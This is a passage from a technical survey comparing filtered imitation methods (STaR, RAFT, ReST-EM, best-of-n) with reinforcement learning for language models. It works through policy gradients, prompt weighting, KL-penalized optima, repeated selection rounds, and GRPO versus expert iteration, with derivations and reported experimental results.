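The doubling is nevertheless correct. A reward of +1 or −1 equals 2r − 1, where r is the usual 0/1 reward, and the constant −1 vanishes from the average, as a baseline does. In the example, the ±1 reward gives (0.36, 0.12, −0.48), exactly twice the policy gradient in the table. This holds on average over the model's own samples, not necessarily for any particular pair of answers. Costello and colleagues' experiments don't test the argument, because they include no reinforcement learning for comparison. Four rounds of their loop raised a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model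 from 41.9% to 57.6% on 500 GSM8K questions.

### How much each prompt counts

The factor 1/p doesn't matter for a single prompt, but it varies across prompts, so what the training maximizes depends on how researchers combine them. Davis and Recht (2025) derive the objective for several algorithms in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*

If researchers average over all correct answers pooled across prompts, they divide every prompt's contribution by the same number. The factor 1/p disappears, and the update raises the average success rate, as plain REINFORCE does. If they first average within each prompt and then weight prompts equally, each prompt keeps its own factor of 1/p. Since (1/p) · ∇p is the gradient of log p, the update then raises the average log success rate.

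Suppose a model solves one prompt 10% of the time and another 90% of the time, and each prompt has one right and one wrong answer. Under pooling, both prompts push the logit of their right answer equally hard, by p(1 − p) = 0.09, where p is the solve rate. The easy prompt supplies nine times as many training examples, but each has a ninth of the effect because the model already gives that answer most of the time. With equal weighting, the push is 0.9 for the hard prompt and 0.1 for the easy one.

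A limited number of samples weakens this preference for hard prompts, since a prompt with no correct answer drops out of the round. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and other institutions calculate the effect in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With N samples per prompt, the average weight on ∇p is

(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ) / p.

The numerator is the chance that at least one of the N samples is correct. With one sample, the weight is 1 for every prompt, the same as plain REINFORCE. As N grows, the weight approaches 1/p, and it never exceeds N. Davis and Recht point out that researchers could get exactly 1/p by sampling each prompt until the model gives a fixed number of correct answers. For a prompt that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, that would take about 1,000 samples per correct answer.

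GRPO uses another weighting because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. In the limit of very large groups, its weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The table compares the weights. Only the ratios within a column matter, since the step size can absorb a common factor.

| Success rate | Pooled correct answers, or REINFORCE | Equal weight per prompt, 16 samples | Equal weight per prompt, unlimited samples | GRPO, large groups |
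|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 14.9 | 100 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 1 | 8.1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.1 |

GRPO gives prompts that the model nearly always solves as much weight as those it nearly always fails, while equal weighting favours only the hard ones. Filtered imitation may weight prompts differently from REINFORCE and GRPO, but those two also weight prompts differently from each other, and both are considered reinforcement learning. Weighting across prompts therefore can't be what separates imitation from reinforcement learning.

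Real filtering recipes often fall between pooling all correct solutions and weighting every problem equally. Singh and colleagues drew 32 samples per problem and kept at most ten correct solutions. Problems that the model solved more than about 31% of the time therefore had roughly equal weight, while problems below that rate contributed every correct solution, as in a pool. A problem solved 90% of the time counted about three times as much as one solved 10% of the time.

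Researchers disagree about whether the logarithm of the success rate is a better objective than the success rate itself. The Carnegie Mellon group regards the logarithm as the natural objective when an answer is either right or wrong, because supervised learning also maximizes the log-probability of the correct label. It describes ordinary reinforcement learning as a rough approximation to this objective. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any particular rescaling of the success rate. They argue that the logarithm is the usual likelihood only if a question has a single correct answer, and that a sufficiently flexible model has the same optimum under every rescaling, with all its probability on correct answers. They compare the choice to picking between two standard loss functions in classification, where the better one depends on the task.

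But limited training rarely reaches that shared optimum, so the path towards it may matter. The Carnegie Mellon group tested this with MaxRL, an algorithm that divides each prompt's update by its number of correct answers. MaxRL also draws fresh samples for each step and subtracts a baseline, so it is a policy-gradient method that weights answers as filtered imitation does. On one million small mazes, the group compared it with GRPO and with RLOO, a form of REINFORCE whose baseline is the mean reward of the other answers to the same prompt. MaxRL with four attempts per maze beat RLOO with 128, and with 16 attempts it beat GRPO with 128. On GSM8K, a 360-million-parameter model trained with RLOO or GRPO reached its best accuracy after about ten passes through the questions. MaxRL was slower at first, but it overtook the others after about 30 passes and reached a higher peak. With models of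 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and 16 answers per prompt, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks.

The group designed the method it was testing, and the largest model it used is small by current standards. But the comparison isolates the effect of the weighting, and it suggests that the 1/p factor can help when many prompts are hard. The factor may also do harm when the model can't really solve a prompt. Any answer that passes is then likely to be a lucky guess, and equal weighting gives that guess as much influence as the answers to a prompt the model solves properly.

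### After the first step

A round of filtered imitation takes many gradient steps on one fixed set of answers. Zelikman and colleagues took 40 in their first round and increased the number by 20% in each later round. Only the first step in a round matches a policy-gradient step. Later steps still move the model towards the answers that its earlier version got right, but, as Russo explains, they are no longer policy-gradient steps for the current model.

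In the three-answer example, the fine-tuning gradient for each logit is the answer's share of the training set minus its current probability. The shares stay at 0.75, 0.25 and 0 throughout the round, so the gradient shrinks to zero and the model stops changing as its probabilities approach (0.75, 0.25, 0).

A policy gradient recalculates its direction from fresh samples and never aims at that split. It raises each correct answer's logit in proportion to the answer's current probability, so a starts with a push of 0.18 and b with 0.06. As a pulls ahead, its push grows relative to b's. With very small steps, the policy is about (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) when the success rate reaches 90%. The ratio of a to b has risen from 3:1 to 8:1, and b is no more common than it was at the start. At a success rate of 99%, the ratio is about 24:1. Plain gradient ascent gradually moves away from b, even though a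 and b earn the same reward.

Part of this effect comes from measuring the size of a step in logits. The natural gradient measures it by how much the probabilities change. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows by derivation that the natural gradient adds each answer's reward to its logit. In the example, the logits of a and b rise by the same amount and c's doesn't change, so the ratio of a to b remains 3:1. At a success rate of 90%, the policy is (0.675, 0.225, 0.10) and is moving toward the same target as imitation. Each answer's share grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward, which is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) extends this rule to neural networks, again adding an action's estimated value to its logit.

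Fine-tuning with ordinary gradient steps temporarily changes the ratio of a to b, because its first step is the same as the plain policy gradient's. The ratio climbs above 4:1 before further training on the same data brings it back to 3:1. Researchers usually stop after one or two passes over the data, when the ratio may still be high.

The fixed set is also only a sample, and ten answers from the starting policy have a 35% chance of containing no b. Imitation then pushes the policy toward always giving a, and b is lost by chance rather than because of the reward.

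In a language model, the parameters that produce one answer also affect the others, so these figures show tendencies and don't predict what a real training run will do. They are still a reason to track how many correct methods a model retains, since two runs with equal success rates can differ greatly in this. Xiong and colleagues found that entropy fell quickly when they trained only on correct answers, which is consistent with the plain-gradient case.

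Methods that restart from the original model differ from the policy gradient even at the first step of a round. STaR and ReST-EM fine-tune the original model on answers sampled from the latest one. Suppose a and b are correct, and the original model answers a 30% of the time, b 10% and c 60%, while the latest model answers a 80% of the time, b 10% and c 10%. The latest model's correct answers are then 89% a and 11% b. Fine-tuning the original model on them starts with a gradient of (0.59, 0.01, −0.60), whereas its own correct answers would give (0.45, 0.15, −0.60). The first step therefore favors a more strongly because the latest model does. RAFT continues from the latest model, so the answers in each round come from the model it is about to train.

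Russo argues that reusing old samples is a defect only if the aim is to follow the current policy's gradient. In filtered imitation, the old samples define the target, and more steps on them bring the model closer to it.

### Expectation-maximization and reward-weighted regression

In 1997 Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton showed how to use expectation-maximization, a method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden, for reinforcement learning. Here the observed fact is that the model succeeded, and the hidden part is the answer it gave. The expectation step computes how likely the current policy is to have given each answer, assuming that it succeeded. By Bayes' rule, the result is the expert that filtering produces, which is the current policy with its failures removed. The maximization step fits the policy to this expert by maximum likelihood, which is fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues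 derived ReST-EM this way and showed that alternating the two steps never lowers a certain lower bound on the log-probability of success. They identified sampling as the main difference from ordinary reinforcement learning, which keeps collecting data with the newest policy, while ReST-EM uses the previous round's policy until the fit is complete.

Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal brought the idea to robot control in 2007 as reward-weighted regression. The method samples actions, weights each by its reward, and fits a new policy to the weighted actions. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues derived the exact result of one round in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021). The new probability of an action is its old probability multiplied by Q/V, where Q is the expected reward after taking that action and V is the average over all actions. An action that is 20% better than average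 becomes 20% more likely. If a complete answer earns a reward of 0 or 1, Q/V is 1/p for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, where p is the model's probability of answering correctly, and the method becomes filtered imitation.

They proved that the expected reward never falls from one round to the next, and that it rises wherever the policy chooses between actions of different value. Repeated rounds converge to the best possible policy. If there are finitely many situations and actions, the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as a geometric sequence.

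An example from Russo shows how slow this can be. A program chooses between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and at first it picks each half the time. Among its successes, 50.5% came from the better option, so imitating them raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. Each further round multiplies the odds of choosing the better option by 50.5/49.5, or about 1.02. The program would need about 230 rounds to choose the better option 99% of the time.

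Progress is slow because success depends mostly on chance rather than on the choice. With the same formula, one exact round takes the success rate from 40% to 100% in the three-answer prompt, where each answer is always right or always wrong. Russo proves that the relative gain at each decision, with later decisions held fixed, equals the variance of Q divided by the square of its mean. This is 0.0001 for the two options. For the three answers it is 0.24/0.16 = 1.5, a gain of 150%.

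Language models don't meet the conditions of these theorems. Štrupl and colleagues assume that the policy can be set freely and independently in each situation, that the algorithm knows Q exactly, and that the starting policy gives every action some probability. Their main proof also requires strictly positive rewards, and they treat rewards of zero separately. A language model shares its parameters across prompts, learns from a handful of samples and has to generalize to questions outside the training set. Štrupl and colleagues say that such a model can be expected to reach a local optimum at best. The theorems therefore describe a perfectly executed round, and real rounds can fall well short of that, as RAFT's did.

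Štrupl and colleagues treat reward-weighted regression as an established family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, which would make filtered imitation, its special case for 0/1 rewards, reinforcement learning too. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, go further and describe many reinforcement-learning algorithms as alternating between finding good data and imitating it. They say the search for data should favour high reward while staying close to the current policy. One of their examples, which they call inefficient, is to run a noisy version of the policy and keep the 10% of attempts with the highest reward. On this view, collecting and selecting the data makes the process reinforcement learning, and the fine-tuning step is ordinary supervised learning.

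The guarantee of improvement depends on keeping each success with the task that produced it. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, study a variant that relabels attempts, so that a robot that misses its goal but ends up somewhere else supplies a successful example for that other place. They show that relabelling first averages the policies for different tasks and then improves the average, and that the averaging can lose more than the improvement gains. In their example with two tasks, one round lowered the reward by 13%, and in some cases further rounds make the policy steadily worse. Filtered imitation avoids the averaging if each answer stays with its own prompt. STaR's rationalization changes the prompt by adding a hint, so the identity with the policy gradient doesn't cover those examples.

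## How hard selection pushes: best-of-n and repeated rounds

To isolate the selection rule's effect on how far a model moves, suppose every round is exact, meaning the fine-tuned model gives each answer the same probability it has among the selected answers. This requires unlimited samples and a model flexible enough to imitate them perfectly. The KL divergence of the new policy from the base model then depends only on the selection rule and the score. It measures the distance to the round's target, which real training may not reach.

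### A right-or-wrong filter

Suppose a verifier accepts a share p of the base model's answers to a prompt. After exact imitation, every answer the new policy gives is 1/p times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is the logarithm of that ratio:

KL = ln(1/p) = −ln p.

A success rate of 40% gives 0.92 nats, 10% gives 2.30 and 0.1% gives 6.91. Filtering therefore changes a model most on the prompts it usually fails, as long as sampling finds at least one correct answer.

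The filtered policy is the closest to the base model of all policies that always answer correctly. Any such policy's divergence from the base model equals −ln p, where p is the base model's success rate, plus its divergence from the filtered policy. In the earlier example, answers a and b are correct and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. The filtered policy keeps both answers in a ratio of 3:1 and is 0.92 nats from the base model, while a policy that always gives a is 1.20 nats away. Plain gradient ascent on the success rate drifts towards always giving a, so it moves further from the base model for the same accuracy.

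If each answer is always right or always wrong, a second exact round changes nothing, because every answer now passes the filter and the model learns to copy itself. When chance also affects the outcome, as in Russo's example, further rounds keep improving the model a little.

### The best of n answers

A graded score lets the selection continue past the point where every answer is acceptable. To see how far best-of-n moves a model, give each answer a rank u, the share of the base model's answers that score lower. If no two answers tie, the rank of a random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the new policy, as Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, show:

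π(y) = π₀(y) · n · uⁿ⁻¹,

where π₀ is the base model. With n = 4, the highest-ranked answers become four times as likely, a median answer half as likely, and an answer at the 25th percentile one-sixteenth as likely.

The KL divergence is the average of ln(n · uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected answers. Their average ln u is −1/n, so

KL = ln n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the base model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 nats for n = 4. It doesn't depend on the prompt or the scale of the score, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers. A right-or-wrong filter moves the model further on hard prompts than on easy ones. An answer from the best-of-n policy outranks one from the base model with probability n/(n + 1), or 80% for n = 4.

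Language models can produce the same text twice, which breaks the assumption of no ties. The formula is then an upper bound, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) derive the exact distribution. The probability of returning y simplifies to the chance that all n samples score no better than y, minus the chance that they all score worse. If a model has four equally likely answers with different scores, the best of four samples is the top answer 68% of the time, and the divergence is 0.59 nats instead of the formula's 0.64. The divergence in this example can't exceed ln 4 = 1.39 nats for any n. Gui and colleagues consider the gap between the formula and the exact value negligible for long answers, where any particular text is very unlikely.

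### Repeating the round

The second round samples from the best-of-n policy. With u still measuring rank among the base model's answers, one of these samples ranks below u with probability uⁿ, so the best of n samples does so with probability (uⁿ)ⁿ. After k rounds the probability is u raised to the power nᵏ, so k exact rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-nᵏ, as Sessa and colleagues point out.

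| Exact rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single round | KL from the base model, in nats | Share of comparisons won against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 2 | best-of-16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 3 | best-of-64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 4 | best-of-256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |
| 5 | best-of-1024 | 5.93 | 99.9% |

Each additional round adds nearly ln 4, or 1.39 nats, to the distance, even after the third round, when the win rate barely changes. Repeated rounds also need fewer samples. Each round samples four answers for every one it keeps, whereas a single round with the effect of all five would sample 1,024.

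The calculation assumes that every round is exact and uses the same score. If developers retrain the reward model between rounds, the ranking changes and the powers no longer multiply. Ten exact rounds of RAFT with 32 answers per prompt would equal about best-of-10¹⁵, at 33.7 nats, but Dong and colleagues' actual loop fell far short of that.

The divergence also stops growing once the model's answers all tie on the score. If best-of-4 ranks answers by a right-or-wrong verdict and keeps a wrong one when all four fail, exact rounds raise a success rate of 10% to 34%, then 81%, then 99.9%. The divergence levels off at 2.30 nats, which a filter that keeps only right answers reaches in one round.

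### The optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximizes

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the price of moving away from the base model. Its optimum has a simple form, known as an exponential tilt:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out in full, takes two steps. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r = β(ln π* − ln π₀ + ln Z). Putting this in place of r turns the objective into β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*). Since Z doesn't depend on π, the objective is highest when the divergence from π* is zero.

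In the three-answer example, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 0.5, the tilt multiplies the odds of success by e² ≈ 7.4. The success rate rises from 40% to 83%, and the ratio of a to b stays at 3:1. As β approaches zero, the success rate approaches 100% and the optimum approaches the filtered policy. So for a right-or-wrong reward, one exact round of filtered imitation gives the same policy as KL-penalized reinforcement learning in the limit of a vanishing penalty.

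Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the optimum counts as a Bayesian update. The base model is the prior, the probability distribution over texts before any evidence. Suppose r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r) is the likelihood of the evidence "this text is inoffensive", and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this likelihood and divides by Z. The resulting posterior is the distribution of the base model's texts given that they are inoffensive. It is the optimum above with β = 1, and other values of β strengthen or weaken the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the update as modest when the penalty is strong.

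If the evidence is an absolute rule, such as "never curse", the likelihood is 1 for samples that follow the rule and 0 for samples that break it, so the posterior is the filtered policy. Discarding the samples that break the rule and drawing again is rejection sampling, a standard way to sample from a posterior. Filtered imitation then trains the model on the accepted samples.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. Reward maximization without a penalty puts all the probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward is perfect and training explores every possibility. Methods that approach a target distribution by minimizing a different divergence are not equivalent to reinforcement learning, but they get comparable results. The researchers infer that KL-penalized training succeeds because it approaches a target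 distribution, not because it maximizes reward. If they are right, whether filtered imitation is reinforcement learning matters less than whether both procedures approach the same posterior.

The argument depends on wanting varied outputs. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge the case for caring only about the single best output in tasks such as translation, but argue that a full distribution is still useful there for measuring uncertainty. They also note that their account doesn't explain why average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training on human preferences. An exponential tilt produces exactly this relationship if the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution, so the pattern may reflect the rewards more than the training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cautions that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping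 training once the divergence reaches a set level.

### Best-of-n as a penalized optimum

The best-of-n policy is also an exponential tilt. Its factor n · uⁿ⁻¹ equals n · exp((n − 1) · ln u), which is the optimum for a reward of ln u and a penalty of β = 1/(n − 1). Choosing the best of four answers therefore gives the same result as perfect reinforcement learning with β = 1/3 on the logarithm of each answer's percentile rank. Sessa and colleagues give a version that allows for repeated texts. They note that the logarithm penalizes bad answers more than it rewards excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th raises the reward as much as moving from the 10th to the top. They conjecture that this makes the reward harder to exploit.

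Gui and colleagues describe best-of-n as "essentially equivalent" to KL-penalized training under a monotone transformation of the reward, which changes the scores but not their order. They also asked which policy wins most often against the base model at a given KL divergence. Because the win rate is the average rank u, the best policy tilts the base model by exp(c · u), with c chosen to give the required divergence. At 0.19 nats, this policy wins 67.6% of comparisons and best-of-2 wins 66.7%. At 0.64 nats, it wins 80.4% and best-of-4 wins 80.0%. The gap is largest at n = 2 and stays under one percentage point, so best-of-n is nearly optimal by this measure.

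The win rate is a natural measure when the score comes from human comparisons, which rank answers but don't measure how far apart they are. If the size of the reward matters, tilting by the reward does better than best-of-n, since it gives the highest average reward possible at each divergence. If the rewards are normally distributed, then at a divergence of 0.64 nats the tilted policy's average is 1.13 standard deviations above the base model's, compared with 1.03 for best-of-4. At 5.93 nats, it is 3.4, compared with 3.2 for best-of-1024. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the difference between the two methods disappears for very long answers if n grows exponentially with their length.

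These optimality results concern the score used to rank answers. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that a scorer that misranks very few pairs of answers can still cause an arbitrarily large loss of true reward.

### Two ways to train for the same target

Using best-of-n at inference requires generating n answers for every reply, so several groups have trained models to give best-of-n answers directly. They all aim for the same target, π_BoN, but minimize different divergences. The forward divergence, KL(π_BoN‖π), gives ordinary fine-tuning on the best of n samples, as in RAFT. The backward divergence, KL(π‖π_BoN), gives a policy gradient with the reward and penalty of the previous subsection. Sessa and colleagues derive both gradients. Filtered imitation and reinforcement learning are thus two ways of fitting a model to the same distribution,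 and a model that could fit it perfectly would reach the same policy either way. A model that can't fit it perfectly tends to spread over too many answers with the forward divergence and to concentrate on too few with the backward one.

Fine-tuning alone did badly in two of these studies. Gui and colleagues drew eight answers per prompt from a 2.8-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned it on the best one, but the win rate improved only marginally. Exact imitation of the best-of-eight answers would have won 89% of comparisons. They attribute the shortfall to inefficient use of data, since fine-tuning discards the other seven answers. Their method, BoNBoN, adds a second loss that compares the best answer with the worst. This loss trains the model toward the gap in log-probability that the best-of-n formula implies, so the penalty needs no separate setting.

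BoNBoN won about 85% of comparisons and changed the length of the answers only slightly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model, nearly doubled the average length at a comparable win rate. The estimated KL divergence from the base model did not reflect this change, so two models with the same estimate can still give noticeably different answers.

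Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, used only the backward divergence, which they minimized with PPO. The method first estimates each answer's rank by comparing it with samples from the base model, and they found that 250 comparison samples were enough for stable estimates. After that, n is only a number in the reward, so raising it from 4 to 100 requires no more sampling.

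They tested the method by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a range of penalties for each method. They then identified the runs that no other run beat on both win rate and KL divergence. Variational best-of-n produced 50% of these runs, DPO 42%, and BoNBoN and ordinary PPO 4% each. When they used average reward instead of win rate, variational best-of-n again produced 50%, while PPO produced 33%. Fine-tuning on best-of-n samples gave a poor trade-off here too.

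Amini and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with n = 100. A larger reward model that had played no part in training scored the results. Variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO at low sampling temperatures and roughly matched it at high ones. Drawing 100 summaries for each post and keeping the best still beat all the trained models.

BOND, a method by Sessa and colleagues, averages the two divergences. On a summarization task with n of 4, 8 and 16, using the average brought the policy close to the target by both measures. Using only the forward divergence produced lower-ranked answers than using the average or only the backward divergence.

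The same researchers tested whether rounds compound in practice. Every 1,000 steps, they replaced the model that supplied the comparison samples with the current policy, so the training target became the best of two or four answers from an improving model. Single-round runs with a fixed n of 4, 8 or 16 levelled off, the smallest n first. The repeated runs kept improving and reached the same reward as the single-round runs at each KL divergence. These results match the formula, although the experiment covers one task and an older model.

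J-BOND, used for larger models, repeats best-of-2 with a comparison model that gradually follows the policy. For each prompt, it needs one answer from the policy and two from the comparison model. On Google's Gemma 7B, the KL divergence rose steadily during training, and at the same divergence J-BOND got a higher reward than REINFORCE did with any of four penalty strengths. J-BOND also scored higher than REINFORCE on GSM8K (54.2% against 45.4%) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (31.2% against 26.6%). It led by about a point on two other benchmarks.

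The researchers reported the best checkpoint for each method, which may overstate how well both perform. J-BOND also differs from REINFORCE in its reward, its moving comparison model and its use of fine-tuning, so the benchmark scores don't show which of these helped. A separate test on the same model varied only the mixture of divergences. An equal mixture gave more reward at a given KL divergence than fine-tuning or the policy gradient alone.

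### Retraining on curated outputs

Users can also select outputs without intending to train a model. The image generator Midjourney shows users four pictures for each prompt, and they enlarge the one they like. These choices end up in public datasets that developers may use to train the next model. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse this loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They assume that a user who sees K outputs picks each with probability proportional to exp(r), so outputs with a higher reward r are picked more often but not always. They also assume that each new model matches the distribution of the picks exactly.

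When K is very large, each round multiplies the probability of an output by exp(r) and rescales. After t rounds the factor is exp(t · r), which gives the optimum of KL-penalized reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. So 20 rounds of imitation give the same result as reinforcement learning with β = 0.05, although the imitation step contains neither a reward nor a penalty. Reinforcement learning with a fixed β settles where more reward no longer justifies moving further from the starting model, but the loop doesn't settle this way because its implied penalty shrinks with every round.

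With finite K, no output becomes more than K times as likely in a round, so a small K restrains the loop. The average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(exp(r)) / exp(r*),

where Var is the variance under the current model and r* is the highest reward the starting model can reach. Progress therefore depends on how much the outputs still differ in reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this variance falls to zero. If the starting model has some chance of producing outputs with the top reward, the loop converges to the starting model restricted to those outputs. A right-or-wrong filter reaches the same kind of endpoint in one round.

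Best-of-4 and exponential tilting can be equally strong in a single round but differ over several. Suppose the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution and each round moves the model 0.64 nats from the previous one. Five rounds of best-of-4 end 5.9 nats from the base model, while five rounds of exponential tilting end 15.9 nats away. Best-of-4 narrows the spread of rewards, so later rounds gain less. Tilting shifts a normal distribution without narrowing it, until the rewards approach an upper limit.

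Ferbach and colleagues also prove that if every round mixes the selected outputs with original data, and the selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the total, the KL divergence from the original data stays bounded however many rounds follow. With K = 4 and one-sixth of the data from selected outputs, the bound is 0.92 nats. The average reward still ends up higher than at the start. The human-written outputs in the original version of ReST may have a similar effect, though ReST was not designed around this bound.

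Ferbach and colleagues ran their experiments on small image models. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, they generated 50,000 images per round and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the model produced almost only airplanes within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, so the class proportions became steadily more uneven. Mixing in two real images for every selected one kept the classes roughly balanced while the reward rose and then levelled off. These results illustrate the theorems but are not direct evidence about language models.

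Later work drops the assumptions that the score is fixed and that the people selecting outputs are honest. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), some of the people who select the images try to mislead the model, and adding a limited amount of real data did not protect it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets people's preferences shift in response to what the model produces, and its experiments include text from GPT-2 as well as images. Where the loop settles then depends on both the model and the preferences, so repeated rounds no longer just optimize one fixed reward more strongly.

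## What changes when failed attempts are thrown away

Suppose a model answers a prompt four times and gets one answer right. Filtered imitation trains on the right answer and discards the other three. GRPO trains on all four, raising the probability of the right answer and lowering that of the wrong ones. For a single prompt, the two updates have the same direction on average. Any difference between the methods has to come from the size of the updates, their noise, or effects that build up over many steps.

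### The weight of a wrong answer

In GRPO, the weight of answer i is its advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r stands for the rewards of all the answers to the same prompt and std is their standard deviation. Training multiplies the gradient of every token in the answer by this number. Plain REINFORCE uses the reward itself as the weight, which for a wrong answer is 0 or −1 depending on the scoring convention. GRPO's weights are the same under both conventions, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel the difference. The table gives the weights for a group of four answers.

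| Correct answers out of 4 | Filtered imitation (right / wrong) | REINFORCE with rewards of ±1 (right / wrong) | GRPO (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 0 | – / −1 | – / 0 |
| 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / −1 | 1.73 / −0.58 |
| 2 | 1 / 0 | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 |
| 3 | 1 / 0 | 1 / −1 | 0.58 / −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 / – | 1 / – | 0 / – |

GRPO's weights within a group always add up to zero, so when one attempt in four succeeds, it counts three times as much as each failure. When all four succeed, GRPO skips the group, whereas filtered imitation still trains on it.

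GRPO's average update for a prompt has one part from correct answers and another from wrong ones, and both point in the same direction. The average of ∇log π over all of a model's answers is zero, so pushing correct answers up and pushing wrong ones down produce the same average change, up to scale. The wrong answers' share of the update equals the model's success rate on the prompt. If the model solves a prompt 10% of the time, failures supply 10% of the update, and if it solves the prompt 90% of the time, they supply 90%. Discarding failures therefore weakens training most on prompts that the model nearly always solves.

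Using failed attempts also makes the update less noisy. In the earlier multiplication example, the model gives the right answer 25% of the time and training adjusts only the right answer's raw score. With the average reward as a baseline, an update that uses only correct samples needs 2.25 times as many samples to estimate the direction as accurately as one that uses both correct and failed samples.

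### Early comparisons with PPO

Early evidence suggested that discarding failures did little or no harm. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on two sets of word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP, and compared three ways of handling failures.

Havrilla and colleagues' version of expert iteration is filtered imitation. It samples 96 answers to every training question, removes wrong answers and duplicates, fine-tunes the pre-trained model on the rest, and repeats until accuracy on a validation set stops improving. PPO gives failures a negative weight whenever the reward is lower than its value function predicted. Return-conditioned training keeps failures as labelled examples. For this method, they sampled several continuations from each intermediate step of a solution and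 labelled the step "good" if at least half of them reached the right answer, and "bad" otherwise. The model learned to write steps that match a given label, and at test time they gave it the "good" label.

The table gives percent accuracy when the model takes the most probable token each time.

| Method | GSM8K, after fine-tuning on human solutions (7B / 13B) | GSM8K, from the pre-trained model (7B / 13B) | SVAMP, from the pre-trained model (7B / 13B) |
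|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41 / 48 | 5 / 3 | 6 / 5 |
| Expert iteration | 48 / 53 | 31 / 40 | 58 / 69 |
| PPO, reward for the final answer only | 44 / 51 | 32 / 41 | 44 / 51 |
| Return-conditioned training | 45 / 51 | – | – |

Expert iteration did best in most settings, and PPO led in only one, by a single point. Return-conditioned training gained less, even though its training data came from the best expert-iteration model. When the prompt had no label, the return-conditioned model often labelled a step "bad" and then wrote a valid one, which suggests that it had not learned the difference between the two labels. It did worst when trained on equal numbers of good and bad steps, and adding more good ones helped.

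The two methods in this comparison differed in much more than how they treated failures. PPO continued from the starting model under a KL penalty, while expert iteration restarted from the pre-trained model in every round. Expert iteration also used far more samples on GSM8K, about 700,000 per round, compared with roughly 60,000 in total for PPO's best result from the fine-tuned model. When Havrilla and colleagues cut the samples per question from 96 to 4, expert iteration needed about as many samples as PPO and finished a few points lower than it had with 96. They concluded that none of the methods explored far beyond the solutions the starting model could already produce. If so, learning from failures had little chance to help in this experiment.

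### The same loop with and without failures

Xiong and colleagues compared RAFT and GRPO under more similar conditions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base and LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct on Numina-Math, a set of about 860,000 problems that range from Chinese high-school exercises to olympiad questions. In each iteration, the current model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 prompts, and a verifier scored them +1 or −1. RAFT, which imitates only the answers that pass the filter, had the same settings as GRPO and drew new samples equally often, instead of training in a few long rounds.

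Their improved version, RAFT++, borrows two devices from PPO and GRPO that make several steps on one batch safer. The first is a ratio s, which divides a token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. The second is clipping, which keeps s between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For a token with weight A, the objective is

min( s · A, clip(s, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ).

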